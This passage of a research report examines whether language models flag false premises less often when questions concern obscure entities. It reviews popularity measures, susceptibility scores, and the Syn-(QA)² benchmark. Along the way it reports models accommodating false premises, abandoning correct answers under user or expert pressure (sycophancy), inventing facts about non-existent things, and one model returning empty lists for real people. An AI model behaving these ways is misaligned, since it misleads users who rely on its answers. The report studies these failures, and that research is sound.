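# Entity Popularity, Rare Knowledge and Whether Language Models Catch False Premises

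## What counts as catching a false premise, and what makes an entity popular?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, and many people now use them to look things up. The questions people ask often rest on a false premise, which is an untrue statement that a question or request takes for granted. Linguists call this a false presupposition. People tend to make this mistake when a topic is new to them. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) annotated about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for plain-language explanations, and found a false presupposition in roughly a quarter of them.

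Models sometimes correct a false premise and sometimes answer as if it were true. Researchers can test whether models correct false premises more often for famous people, places and facts than for obscure ones, but the result depends a good deal on what a study counts as a correction and how it measures fame.

The question "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" has a false premise, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same question as an example. "Which bands did George Rankin play in?" also has a false premise, because it assumes that Rankin (1887–1957), an Australian soldier and politician, was a musician. Rankin appears in PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 short factual questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues built for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) from Wikidata, the free database of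 facts linked to Wikipedia. PopQA lists him as a politician with a popularity score of 142, or about 142 monthly views of his Wikipedia page, compared with 287,843 for Edgar Allan Poe.

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. Hu and colleagues give the example "How many eyes does the sun have?", which assumes that the sun has eyes. They contrast it with "Does the sun have eyes?", which asks about the claim without assuming it. "Did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" is not a false-premise question for the same reason. "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Facebook?" is a true-premise question because all its assumptions hold.

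### Flagging, accommodation and evasion

A model can handle a false premise in roughly the following ways. The replies are invented for illustration.

| Reply | "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" | "Which bands did George Rankin play in?" |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | "Zuckerberg didn't found Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin did, in 1998." | "Rankin was an Australian politician and soldier, not a musician." |
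| Accommodation | "Mark Zuckerberg founded Google in 2004." | "Rankin played in several Melbourne dance bands in the 1920s." |
| Evasive answer | "Google grew from a small start-up into one of the world's largest companies." | "Rankin had a long and varied career." |

Flagging means telling the user, openly or by a clear correction, that the premise is false. Yu and colleagues trace this standard to the linguist Kaplan, who argued in 1978 that an adequate answer to a question with a false presupposition denies that presupposition. Accommodation means answering as if the premise were true. The term comes from linguistics, where it describes a listener who quietly adjusts their beliefs to fit what a speaker took for granted. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of someone who asks how old the king of France is. If the reply is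 "65", the questioner will think they both believe that France has a king.

Many real replies don't fit neatly into the table. In one example from *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the prompt stated that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak developed Google, then asked for Google's original name. The model denied the premise, credited Page and Brin, and answered the question ("Backrub"). This counts as flagging by the definition above. But *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) sorts replies into six categories, and its category for rejected premises covers only replies that give no substantive answer, so the same reply would probably be classed as an ordinary answer. When the researchers steered the model towards anger, it still denied the premise but named one of the real founders as "Larry Mullen". A study therefore has to decide whether to give credit for a flag that comes with a bad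 correction.

"I don't know" is harder to classify, particularly when the question is about someone like Rankin. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked models loaded questions about the positions of German political parties and had annotators label each reply as accommodating the misinformation, rejecting it, or imprecise. If a model said it lacked the knowledge to answer, they counted that as a rejection. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* separates uncertainty and claimed inability from rejecting the premise. A model that says it doesn't know about most obscure people would seem good at catching false premises under the first scheme but not under the second. This report doesn't count "I don't know" as a flag, because it doesn't tell the user that anything is wrong with the question.

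One question can also contain several false premises. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tests models on 100 patient questions that contain 169 false assumptions in total, and reports how often a reply addresses at least one of a question's false assumptions and how often it addresses all of them. It scores accommodation separately, using criteria that clinicians wrote for each question, since a reply can correct a patient's mistake and still give the advice that the mistake led them to seek.

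### The flagging rate, the false-alarm rate and AUROC

The flagging rate is the share of false-premise questions in which the model flags the premise. The false-alarm rate is the share of true-premise questions in which the model flags the premise. Both are needed because a model that flagged every premise would have a perfect flagging rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a model that explicitly contested none of the false premises in questions from *CREPE* when given an ordinary prompt. With an added instruction to point out any false assumption, it contested 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case wrongly stating that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". If a quarter of 1,000 questions had false premises, as on Reddit, those rates would yield 185 justified challenges and about 428 unjustified ones. Hu and colleagues got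 much better results by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a mixture of false-premise and general questions. It caught 86.7% of the false premises in their test and wrongly rebutted 1.4% of general questions. However, people had deliberately written those false premises to be obvious, which makes them easier to catch than the misunderstandings of Reddit users.

A study comparing famous and obscure entities needs to measure how often a model challenges false premises and how often it challenges sound questions at each level of fame. Suppose a model challenges 60% of false premises about obscure people and 40% of those about famous people, but also challenges half of the sound questions about obscure people and almost none about famous people. It may simply be more likely to challenge any question with an unfamiliar name, rather than better at spotting errors about obscure people.

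Some studies use a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no flag and often report AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half.

Say a detector gives three false-premise questions suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true-premise questions scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. In eight of the nine possible pairs of a false-premise and a true-premise question, the false-premise question has the higher score (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for objecting, but the detection and false-alarm rates do. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of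 the three false premises and raises one false alarm. At 0.65 it flags the same two and raises none.

### Measures of popularity and what they miss

Entity popularity is how widely documented a person, place or thing is. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers use stand-ins.

Wikipedia page views are the most common measure of popularity. Mallen and colleagues chose them partly because they are easy to look up. Counting how often an entity appears in billions of words of training text takes enormous computation or gives noisy estimates, and the developers of models such as GPT-3 have not released their training text. But page views change with public interest, which *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) lists as a limitation. Interest can also surge after a model's training ends, and those later views don't reflect what the model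 saw. PopQA gives monthly views, while *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) uses views over nine years, so Rankin's 142 isn't comparable with a score of 142 from a study that uses a different period.

Page views track how often an entity appears in a model's training text fairly well overall, but barely at all for the rarest entities. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with the number of times each entity's name appeared in the training text of the OLMo models, which is public. Across all 2,000 entities, the rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means the two measures put entities in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Among the entities with the fewest mentions it was 0.10, and for people in that group it was 0.003.

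The sample contained only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. Leaving out the middle raises the overall correlation, while the smaller variation within the rare group lowers the correlation there. Even so, page views seem good for telling Poe from Rankin and bad for ranking Rankin against other obscure politicians. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) instead measured the probability each of 22 models assigned to an entity's name. Its rank correlation with page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models.

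Popularity can also be measured by the number of Wikidata statements, the individual facts the database holds about an entity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses this count, and in its sample 62% of entities had fewer than 20 statements and only the top 5% had 50 or more. The many entities that are each rarely mentioned make up the long tail, a term that also covers the many possible questions people rarely ask. Statement counts leave out facts that Wikidata's contributors haven't entered. For example, PopQA takes its accepted answers from Wikidata, and for Rankin it accepts "politician" but not "soldier", though he rose to major general.

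A related measure of popularity, the number of facts in a large database that point to an entity, can be a poor guide to how often the entity appears in ordinary writing. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 such facts but appeared only once each in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Across 35,868 entities, the correlations between this count, page views and frequency in the Wikipedia sample ranged from only 0.26 to 0.41.

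Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, measure popularity by the number of Wikidata language editions, which in practice is the number of languages in which Wikipedia has a page on the entity. This count is steadier than page views, but it is coarse and favours international subjects. A politician whom everyone in one country knows can score below a minor footballer with short pages in thirty languages. *KGHaluBench* (2026) instead combines several measures, including page views, links, statements and references. This evens out the quirks of each measure but makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a result.

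Pretraining frequency is how often an entity's name appears in the text the model was first trained on. It comes closest to what we want to know, but measuring it takes a lot of computing. Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 computers for seven days to index 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Outsiders can't compute it at all when a developer keeps its training text private. The count for a name can also differ from the count for the entity. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt* that "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, while a text about the team may only say "the team". When they searched for entities by all their known names, ignoring capital letters, the share of correct matches fell as low as 27%. Mozafari and colleagues used a language model to throw out ambiguous names, which prevents overcounting but also loses the real mentions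 that used those names.

The co-occurrence count is how often two names, such as "Google" and "Larry Page", appear together in the training text. Gottesman and colleagues found that it tracks correct answers better than page views do. However, it doesn't record how the two are related. "Google" and "Mark Zuckerberg" probably appear together in many news stories, though he didn't found Google. For a question that assumes he did, researchers must also choose whether to count that pair or "Google" and "Larry Page".

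Shared names complicate nearly all of this. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation* gathered sets of entities with the same name and found about three per set on average. One PopQA question asks for the occupation of "Paris" and expects the answer "actor", for a person whose page gets 126 views a month. A simple count of the word "Paris" in training text would make this actor look like one of the most famous people in the world. *To Know or Not To Know?* estimates how ambiguous a name is by counting the entries on its Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists what the name can refer to.

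Shared names are especially a problem for false-premise questions, because a premise is false only about a particular person. If a model answers the band question with the career of a musician named George Rankin, its answer may be accurate but about the wrong man. A fair test would have to specify which Rankin the question is about.

### Popular entities, popular facts, popular questions

The popularity of an entity, of a fact about it, and of a question are easy to confuse. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) separates the first two by counting how often Wikipedia mentions an entity, and how often it mentions that entity together with a certain kind of fact, such as where someone studied. Chicago is at the 95th percentile among entities in the dataset, and which country it is in is at the 97th percentile among facts. George H.W. Bush is at about the 90th percentile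 among entities, but where he was educated is only at the 42nd among facts. The novelist Ellen Litman is obscure on both measures, at the 10th and 18th. A false premise about Bush's schooling therefore concerns a famous man and a moderately popular fact, but a study that sorts questions by page views alone would classify it as famous. Ni and colleagues go further, separately scoring the entity in the question, the entity in the answer, and how often the two appear together.

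The popularity of a question is how often people ask it, although Ni and colleagues use "question popularity" to mean the fame of the entity in the question. Zuckerberg is famous, and so is the fact that Page and Brin founded Google, but hardly anyone seriously asks when Zuckerberg founded Google. Hu and colleagues think models fail to catch false premises partly because such questions rarely appear in natural text, so models get little training on them.

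### Answer confidence and the direct knowledge check

Answer confidence is the probability a model gives to the words of its own reply to the question as asked. Ni and colleagues compute it as the average probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_{<i})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *gᵢ* is the *i*-th token. For example, a three-token reply with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.7.

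A direct knowledge check asks the model about the underlying fact without including the false premise, for example "Who founded Google?" or "What was George Rankin's occupation?" Hu and colleagues paired "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" with "Do tigers lay eggs?" Lachenmaier and colleagues asked about each fact twice, once so that the right answer was yes and once so that it was no, so a model that agrees with everything can't pass.

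## Why would popularity affect what a model catches?

Popularity could matter because training data contains far more text about famous people than about obscure ones, so models learn more facts about them. Models are also less likely to abandon well-learned facts when a question contradicts them. And if a claim about a famous person appears nowhere in all that text, its absence is a reason to doubt it. If this is right, a model should flag more false premises about Edgar Allan Poe than about George Rankin.

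Researchers have tested parts of this argument separately, mostly on tasks without false premises. The evidence that models know more about famous subjects is much stronger than the evidence that they are better at sticking to that knowledge when a prompt contradicts it.

### Do models know more about famous subjects?

Early evidence suggested that popularity matters. Mallen and colleagues used PopQA to show that models recall facts better about more popular entities. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) then tested 16 models on about 18,000 short questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. They ranked entities by popularity and split the ranking into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. Because a few entities attract most of the attention, the least popular group contained over 99.9% of the films.

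GPT-4, one of the best models at the time, correctly answered 40.3% of questions about the most popular group, 33.4% about the middle group and 19.0% about the least popular. The share of questions it got wrong also fell, from 23.3% for the most popular group to 15.9% for the least popular. This is because the prompt allowed models to answer "unsure", and GPT-4 gave no answer to about 65% of questions about the least popular group, compared with 36% for the most popular. When it did answer, it was wrong 37% of the time about the most popular entities and 46% about the least popular. Meta's Llama 2 70B gave no answer to a little over half the questions in every group, and the share it got wrong rose from 30.3% to 38.6% as popularity fell.

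This difference in how models handle ignorance could affect how they respond to false premises. In one example from the study, GPT-4 said that Tj Singh, who worked on the 2012 film *John Carter*, was an actor. Singh works in visual effects. If a user asked which character Singh played in the film, a model that made this mistake would have no reason to object. A model that was unsure about Singh wouldn't know the premise was false either, but it might be less likely to make up a character.

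*Beyond Questions*, a newer study of popularity from June 2026, asked models to list everything they knew about an entity and compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. Recall is the share of the facts in those pages that a model's list covers, and precision is the share of the model's statements that the pages support. The study tested 200 entities in each of three groups, based on how many Wikidata statements an entity has.

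| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 statements | 50 or more statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

Recall for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 improved almost entirely in the top group, the best-documented 5% of entities. A study comparing obscure entities with moderately well-known ones might therefore find little difference. Llama 4 Scout recalled very little about any group.

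GPT-5.4's precision fell as popularity rose, but this is weak evidence that the model has more false information about famous entities. The prompt suggested listing 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and longer lists tend to be less precise. When the researchers varied these numbers in another experiment, GPT-5.4's precision dropped from 66% with the smallest numbers to between 52% and 55% with larger ones. An unsupported statement also isn't necessarily false. In the study's main test, the documents contradicted under 5% of GPT-5.4's statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 28%.

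These studies use Wikidata counts, votes and similar measures to estimate how much a model has read about something. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead counted names in the training text of two OLMo models and of GPT-J, an older open model. They also looked for facts inside the models rather than only checking their answers.

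When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers represent "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers, *s*. By the last layer it has produced another list, *o*, which leads to the word "trumpet". The calculation in between is complicated, but for some kinds of fact a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

*W* is a grid of numbers and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The same *W* and *b* have to work for every musician and instrument. The researchers estimated them from eight examples of each kind of fact, then used the formula to edit the model's representation of a subject, for example to make the model say Miles Davis plays the guitar. They measured how often the edits worked. If the edits nearly always work, the model encodes that kind of fact in a simple and consistent way.

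In the OLMo models, the success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for how often the object did. How often the text mentions Miles Davis therefore seems to matter less than how often it mentions him together with the trumpet. For the question about Zuckerberg and Google, this suggests that the best predictor of whether a model knows the truth is how often "Google" appears with "Larry Page" or "Sergey Brin".

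The edits worked over 90% of the time on average once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo model's. In copies of the OLMo models saved at different stages of training, it made little difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late.

However, these correlations compare kinds of fact, such as companies' chief executives or countries' largest cities, using averages over many entities, so they don't show that a model encodes facts about a famous musician more cleanly than facts about an obscure one. A model can also answer correctly without a simple encoding. Given a few examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, though the edits worked only 44% of the time for this kind of fact. On average, a star and its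 constellation had appeared together only about 21 times.

The order of the names in a question can also matter. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OLMo 2 models would confirm facts that are true in both directions, such as marriages, each way round. One model agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. For couples in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times in the training text and the other no more than 1,000 times, the largest model confirmed 71% of marriages when the question began with the more famous person and 45% when it began with the less famous one. The order made no significant difference when both names appeared at least 100,000 times.

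The model generally confirmed more facts when the rarer of the two names was more common. For places that border each other, the share it confirmed rose from 15% when the rarer name appeared no more than 1,000 times to 67% when both names appeared at least 100,000 times. Marriages fit the pattern less well, since the model confirmed only 67% of those between two famous people.

All the statements in this study were true, so a model that always answered yes would have got a perfect score. The researchers also tried up to 36 versions of each statement, using different forms of the names, and counted the fact as recognised if the model confirmed any of them. The results may therefore partly reflect a tendency to agree with statements that contain familiar names.

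Famous entities differ from obscure ones in more than how often they appear in text, so these correlations don't prove that frequency itself makes the difference. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* by changing the frequencies. They trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences that compared, for example, the areas of two countries. Ordinary text mentions some names far more than others. China appears 441 million times in the OLMo 2 training text, and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When the researchers made the names appear about equally often, the models learned to make correct comparisons sooner.

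When names kept their natural frequencies in the training text, the models went through an early phase of choosing whichever name they had seen more often. A model that does this wrongly answers that France is larger than Brazil, because France appears about three times as often. This tendency faded with more training but never fully disappeared, so popularity can cause errors as well as prevent them. OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) showed a similar sequence, though the researchers didn't alter their training text.

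### Do models hold on to what they know about famous subjects?

A model can fail to correct a question that contradicts a fact it has learned. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score, called susceptibility, for how easily text in the prompt changes a model's answer about an entity.

To calculate it, they take a question about an entity, such as "What was Poe's occupation?" They put a sentence *c* before it, such as "Poe was a sailor", and look at how the probability of each possible answer *a* changes. Let *rₐ* be the probability of answer *a* after this sentence, and *mₐ* its average probability across all the sentences. The effect of a single sentence is its persuasion score:

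$$\psi_c = \sum_{a} r_a \log \frac{r_a}{m_a}$$

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weights it by how likely the answer is after this sentence, and adds up the results for all the answers. The persuasion score is zero if the sentence leaves the probabilities at their average values, and it grows as the sentence shifts them further. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score over all the sentences, weighted by how likely each sentence is (*w*):

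$$\chi = \sum_{c} w_c\,\psi_c$$

This is the mutual information between the sentence and the answer, or how much knowing the sentence helps predict what the model will say. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads one of two equally likely sentences and has only two possible answers. After reading "Poe was a writer", it gives "writer" a probability of 95%, and after reading "Poe was a sailor", it still gives "writer" 85%. The average is 90%, and the susceptibility is about 0.014 nats. For Rankin, the model gives "politician" 90% after reading that he was a politician, but only 10% after reading that he was a musician. The average is 50%, and the susceptibility is about 0.37 nats, roughly 25 times higher.

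Du and colleagues calculated the score for six Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and whose training text is public. They used 122 kinds of fact from YAGO, a large database. For each kind, they chose 50 real entities, had GPT-4 invent another 50 (such as a person called Udo König), and wrote 600 sentences to put before the questions. These included plain statements, more assertive ones ("Definitely, the capital of…") and negations.

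In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference was not significant in the smallest model and generally grew with model size. This fits the argument, because larger models learn more facts about real entities. But an invented entity is an extreme case of obscurity, since it does not appear in the model's training data.

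The link with frequency among real entities was much weaker. The rank correlation between susceptibility and how often an entity appeared near the right answer in the training text was −0.23. Frequency therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. Entities that often appeared with the right answer rarely had very high scores, so fame seems to limit how easily a model's answer changes. Entities that seldom appeared with it could have high or low scores.

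The score is also an imperfect measure of how models handle false premises. Only six of the 600 sentences mentioned the entity in the question, so the score mostly measures how much a model's answer shifts when it reads sentences about something else. It counts shifts towards the right answer as well as away from it. A score based only on false statements about the entity might have a stronger or weaker link with frequency.

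A follow-up study, *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), casts some doubt on even the difference between real and invented entities. It introduced a faster estimate of susceptibility that needs no sample sentences and measures how much the answer would change if someone slightly altered the numbers that represent the question. Real and invented entities were about equally susceptible on this estimate, but real entities were still slightly less so on the original measure. The researchers say the faster estimate may be at fault. It treats small changes in every direction as equally likely, which may not resemble what happens when a prompt makes a claim about a particular person.

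Liu and colleagues also found that models became more susceptible after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average score rose from 0.34 to 0.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.37 to 0.39 for Llama 3 8B. The Pythia models weren't instruction-tuned, so they may be less easily swayed than the chatbots people use.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on 42,608 factual questions, both alone and with a user's opinion about the answer, typically worded like "I think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" When a model had answered correctly on its own, adding a wrong opinion from the user led it to answer incorrectly about 20% of the time.

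The table shows this rate for the main topics. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how many of three other models could answer it, from none (hardest) to all three (easiest).

| Topic | All questions | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 25.6% | 47.2% | 13.1% |
| Arts and entertainment | 24.6% | 47.3% | 15.5% |
| People and biography | 23.6% | 48.4% | 15.7% |
| Science and technology | 15.5% | 47.2% | 10.9% |
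| Geography | 14.9% | 43.2% | 10.7% |
| Culture and religion | 14.3% | 43.1% | 10.5% |
| History | 12.9% | 41.5% | 9.1% |

Models gave up correct answers more often on sports, arts and biography. Questions on these topics were harder, but the difference remained among questions of the same difficulty, especially easy ones. Models were also more likely to accept a correct opinion on these topics when their own answer had been wrong. Seo and colleagues suggest that models hold knowledge about particular people, works and events less firmly.

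The result for arts and entertainment may be because many of the people and works in that category are obscure, but the study didn't measure popularity, and the category includes both world-famous and forgotten singers. Difficulty had a larger effect than topic and is probably closer to how well models know a fact. But some correct answers to the hardest questions may have been lucky guesses, which would be easy to change.

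The users in this study stated their opinions openly, whereas a false premise is built into the question. "What do you think the answer is?" invites the model to disagree, but "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" doesn't. The prompts also told models to reply with only a word or phrase. A model could give the right answer that way but couldn't point out the user's mistake, so the study didn't measure flagging. A model can also ignore a user's opinion and still answer the question, but it can't give a correct date for Zuckerberg founding Google, because he didn't found it.

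The wording that influenced models most in the study may be more relevant to false premises: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was wrong, this wording reduced average accuracy to 28%, 29 percentage points lower than with no opinion. Even on the easiest questions, accuracy with this wording was only 57%. A false premise also treats a claim as something the user and the model already agree on, so it might influence models more than an ordinary opinion does. If so, knowing the truth would protect a model less, and popularity would matter less too. But this is speculative, and the researchers note that the "we" wording may have made the task more like continuing a story.

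Models go along with users for reasons beyond pleasing them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions along with false claims about the answer. The models were more likely to give up a correct answer when the claim came from a seemingly reliable source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. The researchers think models treat claims in the prompt as evidence and sometimes give them too much weight.

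If that is right, models should hold on to well-documented facts more firmly, because the prompt has more to outweigh. But models differ greatly. In a test where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from reliable sources much less often. How a developer trains a model may therefore matter more for catching false premises than how famous the subject is.

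### Two ways to reject a premise

Even if a model learns and retains a lot about someone, it still has to work out that the premise is false. It can do this in two ways, and popularity affects them differently.

One way a model can catch a false premise is by using a fact that rules it out. For example, a model that has learned that Page and Brin were the only founders of Google can reject a question that assumes Zuckerberg founded it. This can work for obscure people too. A model that has learned that George Rankin died in 1957 can reject the question "What did George Rankin say about the Moon landing?" even if it has learned nothing else about him.

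But many facts don't rule out much. A model can't conclude that Rankin was never in a band just because he was a politician, since a politician can also be a musician. Rankin was both a politician and a soldier. This kind of reasoning works best when a question can have only one answer, such as where someone was born, or when the model knows the complete list, as with Google's founders.

The other way is to notice that the claim would be well known if it were true. Take the question "In which event did Albert Einstein win his Olympic medal?" A scientist can win an Olympic medal, as the mathematician Harald Bohr did in 1908, when he took silver in football. But people have written so much about Einstein that they would have mentioned a medal. If a model has trained on much of this text without learning of one, it has good reason to reject the premise.

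We can put this in terms of probability. Let *d* be the chance that the model would have learned a fact if it were true. To keep things simple, assume that the model never has a record of something false. If it has no record of the claim, then:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{no record})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{no record})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times (1 - d)$$

If three-quarters of questions have true premises, roughly as Yu and colleagues found on Reddit, the odds that a premise is true start at 3 to 1. For Einstein's medal, *d* might be 0.99, which lowers the odds to 0.03 to 1, or about a 3% chance that the premise is true. For Rankin's bands, *d* might be 0.02, because a model probably wouldn't have learned about them even if they had existed. The odds are then 2.94 to 1, and the chance is still about 75%.

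A model that has almost no information about Rankin but reasons perfectly should conclude that he probably was in a band, because the user seems to know something about him and the model has no evidence against the premise. It still shouldn't make up band names, but it has no good grounds for calling the premise false.

A model that has read very little about George Rankin may also have no record of true claims about him, such as the premise of "When did George Rankin become a major general?" Then the lack of a record can't help it tell that premise from the false one about bands. If it rejects claims about him whenever it has no record of them, it will reject both, and if it accepts such claims, it will accept both.

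Even for famous subjects, this approach only works if a model can recognise that it has no record of something, and popularity may affect how well models judge their own knowledge. *Beyond Questions* gives some evidence on whether models can recognise when they have no record. It asked three models to list facts about 100 things that don't exist, and told them to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 made up 213 facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 facts about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made up 617 facts about 91.

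GPT-5.4 did best, but it also returned empty lists for 32 of 100 real people. The researchers suspect that it was withholding information about people, perhaps because of its safety training. An empty list could therefore mean that GPT-5.4 had no information about the subject or that it was withholding it. Either way, the list doesn't inform the user that the subject doesn't exist.

The invented things also varied in how easily a model could infer that they don't exist. One was "U-Bahn Dresden", an underground railway. Dresden is well documented, so a model could reasonably conclude that its training data would mention the railway if it existed. Another was "Valdora Strait". A model's training data may not mention it, but the same could be true of a small strait that does exist.

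This suggests that the effect of popularity should depend on the kind of false premise. It should be largest for claims that no single fact rules out, such as hobbies, minor awards and second careers, because a model can only reject these if it would have expected to read about them had they been true. It should be smaller for birthplaces or dates of death when the model knows the correct answer, since that one fact is enough to reject the premise, however obscure the person is. Two studies could therefore test the same model on the same people and find very different effects of popularity if they used different kinds of premises.

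## Are false premises about obscure entities caught less often?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would apply one kind of false premise, such as a wrong birthplace, to people at different levels of fame and compare how often models flag it.

The closest evidence comes from a study of 2023-era models built around a dataset called Syn-(QA)². GPT-4 was worse at detecting false premises in the study's artificial questions than in questions people had typed into a search engine. This doesn't show that obscure entities caused the difference. Although the researchers call their questions "long-tail", they didn't measure popularity, and the two sets of questions differ in several other ways.

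### How Syn-(QA)² creates false premises

Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) built *Syn-QA2* to test models on questions that people rarely ask. Earlier test sets used questions taken from popular searches and Reddit or written by hand, and the largest had only 751 questions with false assumptions. Daswani and colleagues used a program to generate minimal pairs, in which the two questions differ only in one name, and that difference makes the premise of one of them false.

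The dataset has 1,812 pairs. In 1,165 of them the question rests on a single fact (single-hop), and in the other 647 it takes several linked facts to answer (multi-hop). They made the single-hop pairs as follows:

1. They chose 21 relations from Wikidata, such as "relative of" and "educated at", and sampled 200 pairs of entities for each. One example is that Imran Khan is a relative of Aamir Khan. Both are Indian film actors, and Imran is Aamir's nephew.
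2. They replaced the first entity with a similar one. To measure similarity, they counted matches on eight properties: occupation, sex, birthplace, education, notable work, field of work, political party and awards. If no candidate reached a threshold of three, they dropped the pair. Imran Khan became Ranbir Kapoor, another film actor.
3. They put both versions into a template, giving "What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan?" and the same question about Imran Khan.
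4. They checked the results by hand and removed pairs in which the new premise happened to be true.

Sampling 200 pairs for each of 21 relations gives up to 4,200 facts, but only 1,953 passed the similarity step. The manual check then removed 788 of those, or 40%. Many of these failures probably occurred because the method looks for someone with the same education, party or awards, and such a person often shares the fact in the question too.

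The multi-hop pairs come from HotpotQA, an older set of questions that combine information from different Wikipedia articles. HotpotQA includes both relevant articles and decoys. When a question contained the title of a relevant article, Daswani and colleagues replaced it with the title of the most similar decoy. For example, Roger O. Egeberg and Steven K. Galson are both American public health doctors, so one could replace the other. Of the 893 pairs made this way, 647 passed the manual check.

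### What the models scored

In the main test, models answered yes or no on whether each question contained a false assumption. Half the questions did, so guessing scores about 0.50. For comparison, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B also took this test on real search queries from *(QA)²* (Kim, Htut and colleagues, 2023). The table shows GPT-4's scores.

| Test | Real search queries | Synthetic, single-hop | Synthetic, multi-hop |
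|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, no examples in the prompt | not reported | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Yes or no, four examples | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Yes or no, four examples with written reasoning | not reported | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Yes or no, with search results | not reported | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Free-form answers that human judges accepted | not reported | 0.89 | 0.66 |

With four examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the real queries but 0.60 and 0.67 on the synthetic ones. Daswani and colleagues conclude that long-tail questions are harder. The gap between 0.74 and 0.60 is unlikely to be chance, given 2,330 single-hop questions and several hundred real ones.

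The results with search seem to support the idea that missing knowledge explains the gap. With web search results, GPT-4 did about as well on the synthetic questions as it had on the real ones without search. However, the researchers tested only 120 pairs from each set, because even that cost about $100, and they used a different prompt with five examples. They also didn't try search on the real queries, where it might have raised the score as well and left the gap unchanged.

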